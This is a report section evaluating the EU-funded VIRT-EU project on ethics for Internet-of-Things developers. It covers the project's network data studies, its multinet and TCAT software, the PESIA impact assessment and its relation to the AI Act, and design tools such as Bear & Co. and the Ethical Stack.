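Until 2014 there were fewer than 20 events a month, most of them small. Numbers rose sharply from 2015 and may have peaked in 2017, though incomplete data could account for the apparent decline. Arduino, a cheap circuit board popular with hobbyists, had largely disappeared from the interests listed by newer groups, while cryptocurrency had become common. London was the largest hub, but members gave locations all over the world, perhaps because people joined a group during a stay in Europe and remained members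 after they left.

Shklovski and colleagues say that the Twitter and Meetup data confirmed their choice of London for fieldwork, and that the effect of country on Twitter supported studying local scenes in depth. The Twitter evidence is weak on both points. The researchers had looked for seeds partly through their fieldwork in London and Amsterdam, so a map of the seeds would inevitably show many people there. Both cities were also already the main field sites in July 2018, when the figure for country was still negative. Meetup is better evidence for London because the team searched for groups across Europe.

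The online data were more useful for planning interviews. The fieldworkers used clusters in the data to choose interviewees and questions, and some prominent people had surprisingly few connections. Extending the Meetup study would now be difficult because several organisers, including those of the London IoT group, left the site after its owner, WeWork, announced layoffs in 2019.

### Software for other researchers

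VIRT-EU also planned to measure whether its tools changed developer communities. After the mid-term review, it spent the network team's remaining resources on research software instead, and it never reached the milestone for measuring effects. Shklovski and colleagues cite more than 600 monthly downloads of one program, multinet, as evidence of impact. The downloads suggest that network researchers found the program useful, but they are not evidence of how developers deal with ethics.

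Multinet is a library for R, a programming language for statistics. It analyses networks in which the same people have several kinds of ties, such as follows, mentions and shared topics. *Analysis of Multiplex Social Networks with R*, by Magnani, Rossi and Vega, describes its functions for finding central people, comparing types of tie and detecting communities. The library is still in use. R Observatory's statistics page, *multinet*, lists about 18,100 downloads in the year to August 2026 and a latest version from March 2026. CRAN, the main public collection of R packages, has removed multinet four times since 2021 because its maintainers had not fixed problems in time, but restored it within a few weeks each time.

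The other program, which fared worse, was an extension to DMI-TCAT, a popular tool from the University of Amsterdam for collecting tweets. *Prototype for ethical data research practices* (Magnani, Vega and colleagues, 2019) proposed three functions to make it easier for researchers to comply with the GDPR: replacing users' names with random codes, telling users that a study had collected their tweets, and giving them a copy of their data on request. The project's own data collection, which had begun two years earlier, did not use the extension.

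Notifying people proved almost impossible. The researchers could not usually send private messages to strangers on Twitter, so they had to mention each person publicly, which revealed that the person was part of a study. At Twitter's limit of 2,400 tweets a day, notifying a million people would have taken about 14 months. But Twitter locked the researchers' account after 22 tweets, unlocked it, and locked it again after 52. The researchers argued that they were trying to respect users' legal rights, but Twitter replied that its spam rules prohibited unsolicited mentions.

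DMI-TCAT's developers were not persuaded by the random codes either. They pointed out that anyone could find a tweet's author by pasting its text into Twitter's search box, and they thought the extra software would be a burden to maintain. Magnani and colleagues answered that some research needs only word counts, not the original text, and that hiding names from researchers is a matter of respect even if a determined person could undo it. The developers did not adopt the proposal.

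The program the extension runs on is no longer maintained. Wahl (2022), in *The Future of TCAT*, reported that Twitter had stopped approving new applications to the data services TCAT needed. TCAT's developers archived its code in January 2025. Researchers can still get data from X (formerly Twitter) by paying for access or applying under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the University of Helsinki's *Twitter / X*.

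## What tools did the project make, and how well did they work?

VIRT-EU made an impact-assessment questionnaire, a role-play, several workshops and a set of design exercises, some online and some on paper. These tools helped people talk about ethics when a facilitator was in the room, but worked less well without one. The project never measured whether the tools changed a product.

Before making its own tools, the team reviewed more than 70 existing ethics tools for designers and engineers, including card decks, codes of practice and trust marks. Shklovski and colleagues report that the number of such tools had grown considerably since 2016. They found that few tools prepared a team for conflicts between its own values. Most tool makers did not expect such conflicts, or assumed that the people involved would settle them by talking. Many tools also failed to address power, although a junior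 designer may see a problem and have no say over it. Few tools supported reflection throughout a product's development, and few covered both ethics and the law. The tools often left "ethics" undefined and usually used the word to mean privacy, data security and not harming users.

Most of the tools were free to download, but their makers, often design studios and consultancies, charged for running the sessions. Many lacked the supporting material a team would need to use them on its own. Shklovski and colleagues do not count the tools with each shortcoming, so the review is more useful as a guide to what VIRT-EU wanted to build than as a survey of the field.

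### PESIA, the impact assessment

The GDPR requires organisations to assess the impact of data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. PESIA was a voluntary addition to that assessment. For PESIA's privacy questions, the Torino team compared and merged existing guides from Britain, France, Spain, Catalonia and Ireland. The team found no comparable models for the ethical and social questions, so it first needed a list of values.

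In *Second Report*, Esposito, Mantelero and colleagues (2018) took much of that list from law. They analysed more than 900 documents from the European Court of Human Rights, the European Court of Justice, the data protection authorities of seven EU countries, and the authorities' joint advisory group. Judges and regulators rarely name ethical values, so the researchers inferred them from the reasoning. They inferred non-discrimination from an Italian case in which an estate agency had collected details of people's ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to satisfy owners who wanted to discriminate. They inferred physical integrity, which they classed as part of privacy, from decisions about microchips under the skin. They added transparency, participation, accountability and data protection rights from the GDPR, which was too new to have produced much case law.

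The team then compared these values with the ones LSE's fieldworkers had heard from developers and concluded that the core values were largely the same, but the agreement is weaker than that. Both lists include participation, but the lawyers meant involving users in design, while the developers meant debate and manifestos. According to LSE's notes in the same document, developers had no vocabulary for group bias and discrimination, and did not mention bodily integrity as a concern about wearable devices. The court decisions were useful because they supplied values that developers tended to leave out.

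*Final report on PESIA* (Ruiz, Johnson-Williams and colleagues, 2019) presents the final questionnaire, which has two parts. The privacy part has 88 numbered questions, which begin by mapping the product's data and end with measures against the risks. The part on ethical and social issues uses six short cases, because developers had little practice with such questions. In one case, a factory gives its workers bracelets that track them everywhere, including the restrooms. Under "dignity", the user considers whether any part of the building will be free of monitoring, and under "autonomy", whether workers can still choose their own route and pace.

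In another case, sponsors pay part of the cost of a connected doll, which then speaks their advertisements to children. The questions cover whether the microphone has a physical switch and how to prevent strangers from reaching a child through the doll. One question, about challenging the system's decisions on productivity, was evidently copied from the factory case by mistake.

PESIA has no risk threshold, meaning no level of severity or probability at which an assessment becomes necessary. Esposito and colleagues give two reasons. Developers use it voluntarily, so they can apply it to low-risk products too, and nobody has agreed on how to measure ethical and social risks. Ruiz and colleagues also worry that risk-based thinking can encourage people to manage a problem they could have removed. They compare this to the clean-up of polluted land, where critics say that risk-based methods favoured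 containing the pollution over removing its source. Developers similarly preferred anonymising data to collecting less of it. These are good reasons not to invent a score, but without a threshold, a team can answer every question about the advertising doll and get no instruction from PESIA to stop.

Open Rights Group tested an early version of PESIA at a workshop in London with policy specialists, consumer groups, academics and privacy officers. They liked the project's ethical framework but found PESIA too abstract and general. They thought most potential users would not understand the language and would need to do other exercises before they could answer the questions. A founder with four months of funding left was unlikely to finish an assessment that privacy officers found difficult. Participants at a second workshop, in Amsterdam, were more positive.

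Open Rights Group rewrote the questions in plainer language, added explanations and built an online version that showed users only the sections relevant to them. The online version warned users who reported a risky activity without justifying it, but it did not analyse what they wrote, so it would have accepted almost any text as a justification.

The public could not use the online version when the project ended. Politecnico di Torino had raised concerns about who would be liable if a research product circulated so widely, so the partners put it behind a password and gave only the European Commission access. Shklovski and colleagues say that the partners were still looking into liability and negotiating an agreement on joint use of the results. The text of the questionnaire was public, but Open Rights Group's work to make it manageable had gone into the online version.

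### Human rights assessments and the AI Act

Meanwhile, Mantelero (2018) proposed a broader model for assessing uses of data, the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment. CORDIS's *Values and ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in EUrope* lists the article among VIRT-EU's publications. He thought existing assessments either focused too narrowly on data processing or were too complicated to use. His model combines a self-assessment questionnaire with a committee of experts. The committee addresses a weakness of PESIA, which depends entirely on the knowledge and honesty of the people filling it in.

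The EU AI Act now includes a related duty. Article 27, reproduced in its original wording by the German data-protection firm DATUREX (2024), requires some organisations to assess the impact of a high-risk AI system on fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Like PESIA, the assessment complements the one under the GDPR and involves a questionnaire, for which the EU's AI Office must develop a template.

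Nobody has to carry out these assessments yet. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments that delayed it took effect on 27 July 2026 and also give organisations more leeway in the assessments, according to Fazlioglu (2026), in *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

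Companies and governments were already using human rights impact assessments in other fields, so the similarity is not evidence that PESIA influenced the Act. PESIA was for anyone designing a connected device, whatever the risk, whereas Article 27 applies only to certain organisations that use high-risk AI, so a start-up making a children's smartwatch would normally have no duty under it.

### Bear & Co. and the North Star

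The Copenhagen Institute of Interaction Design led the work on the design tools, which began with workshops for IoT developers in London, Amsterdam and Copenhagen. Many participants wanted to discuss ethics but lacked the words for it, and did not connect it with their daily decisions about materials and funders. The designers therefore created a role-play in which people had to make such decisions.

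In Bear & Co., players join a fictional company whose teddy bear lets parents send voice messages to their children. Before starting work, each player states her values. She then opens a book of dilemmas, reads stories that present different people's views, and must choose between two answers, neither of which is right. At the end of the "workday" she receives a printed receipt that shows how well her decisions matched the values she stated.

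The designers based these steps on the project's three ethical theories. Stating values represents virtue ethics, the stories care ethics, and the forced choice the limits on a person's freedom that matter in the capabilities approach. The forced choice is the least successful of the three. It reflects how few options people have under pressure, but it doesn't let players of Bear & Co. look for more, and the capabilities approach is useful mainly because it prompts people to do that.

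More than 100 people visited the installation at each of two events, the Ars Electronica festival in Linz in September 2018 and a human-computer interaction conference in Glasgow in May 2019. Visitors included employees of Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The installation received an honourable mention in a design award, but it needed a lot of setup and gave groups little opportunity to discuss their choices. The team turned it into a workshop for up to 20 people, and later made another workshop in which participants argue over a design decision without settling it. At the Mozilla Festival in London in October 2019, fifteen people played the developers of a device that tracked employees to improve their work-life balance, and debated who should have access to the data.

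The North Star was a digital exercise that teams could do without a facilitator. It was named after founders' term for the intention that guides a company through development. Team members first compared news stories about connected products that had gone wrong. Each then wrote down some values, and together they grouped, ranked and defined them. They considered how those values might conflict, planned how to put them into practice, and formally committed to them.

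The team tested the North Star through a design competition in 2019. Entrants had to propose connected devices for shared homes, where people of different ages and abilities live together. Those whose first sketch was clear enough received the tool to use while they worked out the details. Four members of the project's advisory board judged the results, and three entries were honoured at Open Rights Group's conference in London that July.

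Six finalists gave feedback. They found the exercise interesting, but it took a long time and was harder to do with colleagues in different places. They could imagine using it once, but did not think it would help throughout development, and they struggled to apply their stated values in practice. Six people is a tiny sample, but competition entrants have some reason to be polite about the organiser's tool, so their criticism is fairly credible. The team had found the same lack of support over the whole development cycle in other people's tools.

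### The Ethical Stack

The last tool, the Ethical Stack, starts with the parts of a product. It is for a team of at least three people with different jobs, such as a designer, a developer and the chief executive. They go online to list the product's materials, its setting, the people making it and any outside companies involved. They then connect their values to these parts and answer questions about the product. The Stack flags any answer that conflicts with a value, and the team works on the problem with paper exercises.

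One of PESIA's six cases is a wristband that helps staff find people who fall ill in a stadium. A team using the Stack to assess it might list the band, the antennas around the building, the event organiser, and the health services and police who may receive the data. The team might then name dignity and safety as its values. One question is whether the device will monitor users in private spaces such as bathrooms. The antennas cover the whole building, so the team would answer yes, and the Stack would flag a conflict with dignity.

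The team then takes a sheet called "What If Everyone In The World" and imagines that everyone wears the band all the time. Someone who collapsed in a locked cubicle would get help sooner. But employers could time bathroom breaks, and the data could reveal that a worker was pregnant or had a bowel disease. The team picks the scenario it most wants to avoid and looks for ways to prevent it. For this step the designers adapted the "bowtie" model, a diagram with the feared event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. A participant from the airline industry had recommended the model at the London workshop.

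Three solutions seem possible. The team could remove the antennas near the bathrooms, send an alert only when someone has been inside for half an hour, or track everyone and delete the data after the event. On the "Options" sheet, the members write down who would argue for each solution and which values it serves. Removing the antennas protects dignity best, but nobody would find the person who collapsed. Full tracking helps the medical staff, but the police could request the detailed data that evening. The sheet leaves the choice to the team. If the team chooses the delayed alert, it records the decision in the Stack and can check later whether the product still matches the team's values.

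Teams can also use the paper exercises without the online part:

| Exercise | What the team does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| State | Agrees on its values | 30 minutes |
| Map | Lays out the product's parts and links values to them | 30 minutes |
| What If Everyone In The World | Imagines universal use and its effects | 45–60 minutes |
| Options | Compares possible solutions | 30 minutes |
| Reflection | Rates how well the product lives up to the values | 20 minutes |

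All five together take less than three hours, and a team can spread them over months, which addresses some of the finalists' complaints about the North Star. The Stack also handles conflicts between values well, because it ties them to a component that somebody can change. It deals less convincingly with power. A designer who dislikes the bathroom tracking can point out that her team claimed to value dignity, which gives her some leverage, but the chief executive can still overrule her. The warning also depends on which values the team has declared. If the team had listed only safety and efficiency, its answer about bathrooms would not have contradicted them.

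### How good is the evidence?

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* states that VIRT-EU's interventions "have been completed and tested". The final report makes more modest claims about the tests. The designers tried tools at various stages of development with five professional groups (a design consultancy, two early start-ups, a more mature start-up and the competition entrants), two groups of students and two workshops of outside experts. Shklovski and colleagues say that the exercises were effective when someone led them in person, but that a stand-alone set "proved much more difficult" to build. Good questions had to push people out of their comfort zone and fit their particular product, and a facilitator could adjust them during a session.

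The developers most in need of help are the least likely to have a facilitator. Facilitation also makes the positive feedback harder to interpret, since a good discussion may be due more to the facilitator than to the worksheet. The team presented the Stack at the ThingsCon conference in mid-December 2019, about two weeks before it submitted the final report. That left no time to find out whether companies used the finished version or changed anything as a result.

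The project originally scheduled tool evaluation and "effect measurement" for its last ten months (VIRT-EU, 2018). At mid-term, the partners replaced the measurement with research software, saying the resources would do more good if spent on direct impact and dissemination.

At about the same time, the team also had to choose between building simpler, more familiar tools, with money left to publicise them, and doing deeper research that would end with prototypes still needing work. They knowingly chose the research. Shklovski and colleagues argue that simpler tools would probably have joined a "veritable graveyard" of ethics tools, or helped companies look ethical without changing. Their review of more than 70 tools gave them grounds for this fear.

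The two decisions do not fit together well. The partners gave up measurement to focus on impact and dissemination, but they also sacrificed publicity so that they could do research in more depth. Researching a tool in depth includes finding out whether it changes anyone's decisions, which is also the best way to tell a useful tool from one that should be abandoned. A large trial would have been unrealistic, but the team could have followed its four companies for six months and recorded which design decisions they changed after using the exercises, and whether they kept those changes after their next meeting with an investor.

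The project's blog, where VIRT-EU describes its tools as prototypes and an alternative to "yet-another-checklist", was still online in April 2026. Cyberwatching.eu, an EU-funded site on cybersecurity and privacy, lists the Ethical Stack as a beta version that people can sign up to try. Neither site gives usage figures. The paper exercises are the most likely to last, since a team that has downloaded them needs only a printer and a few colleagues.
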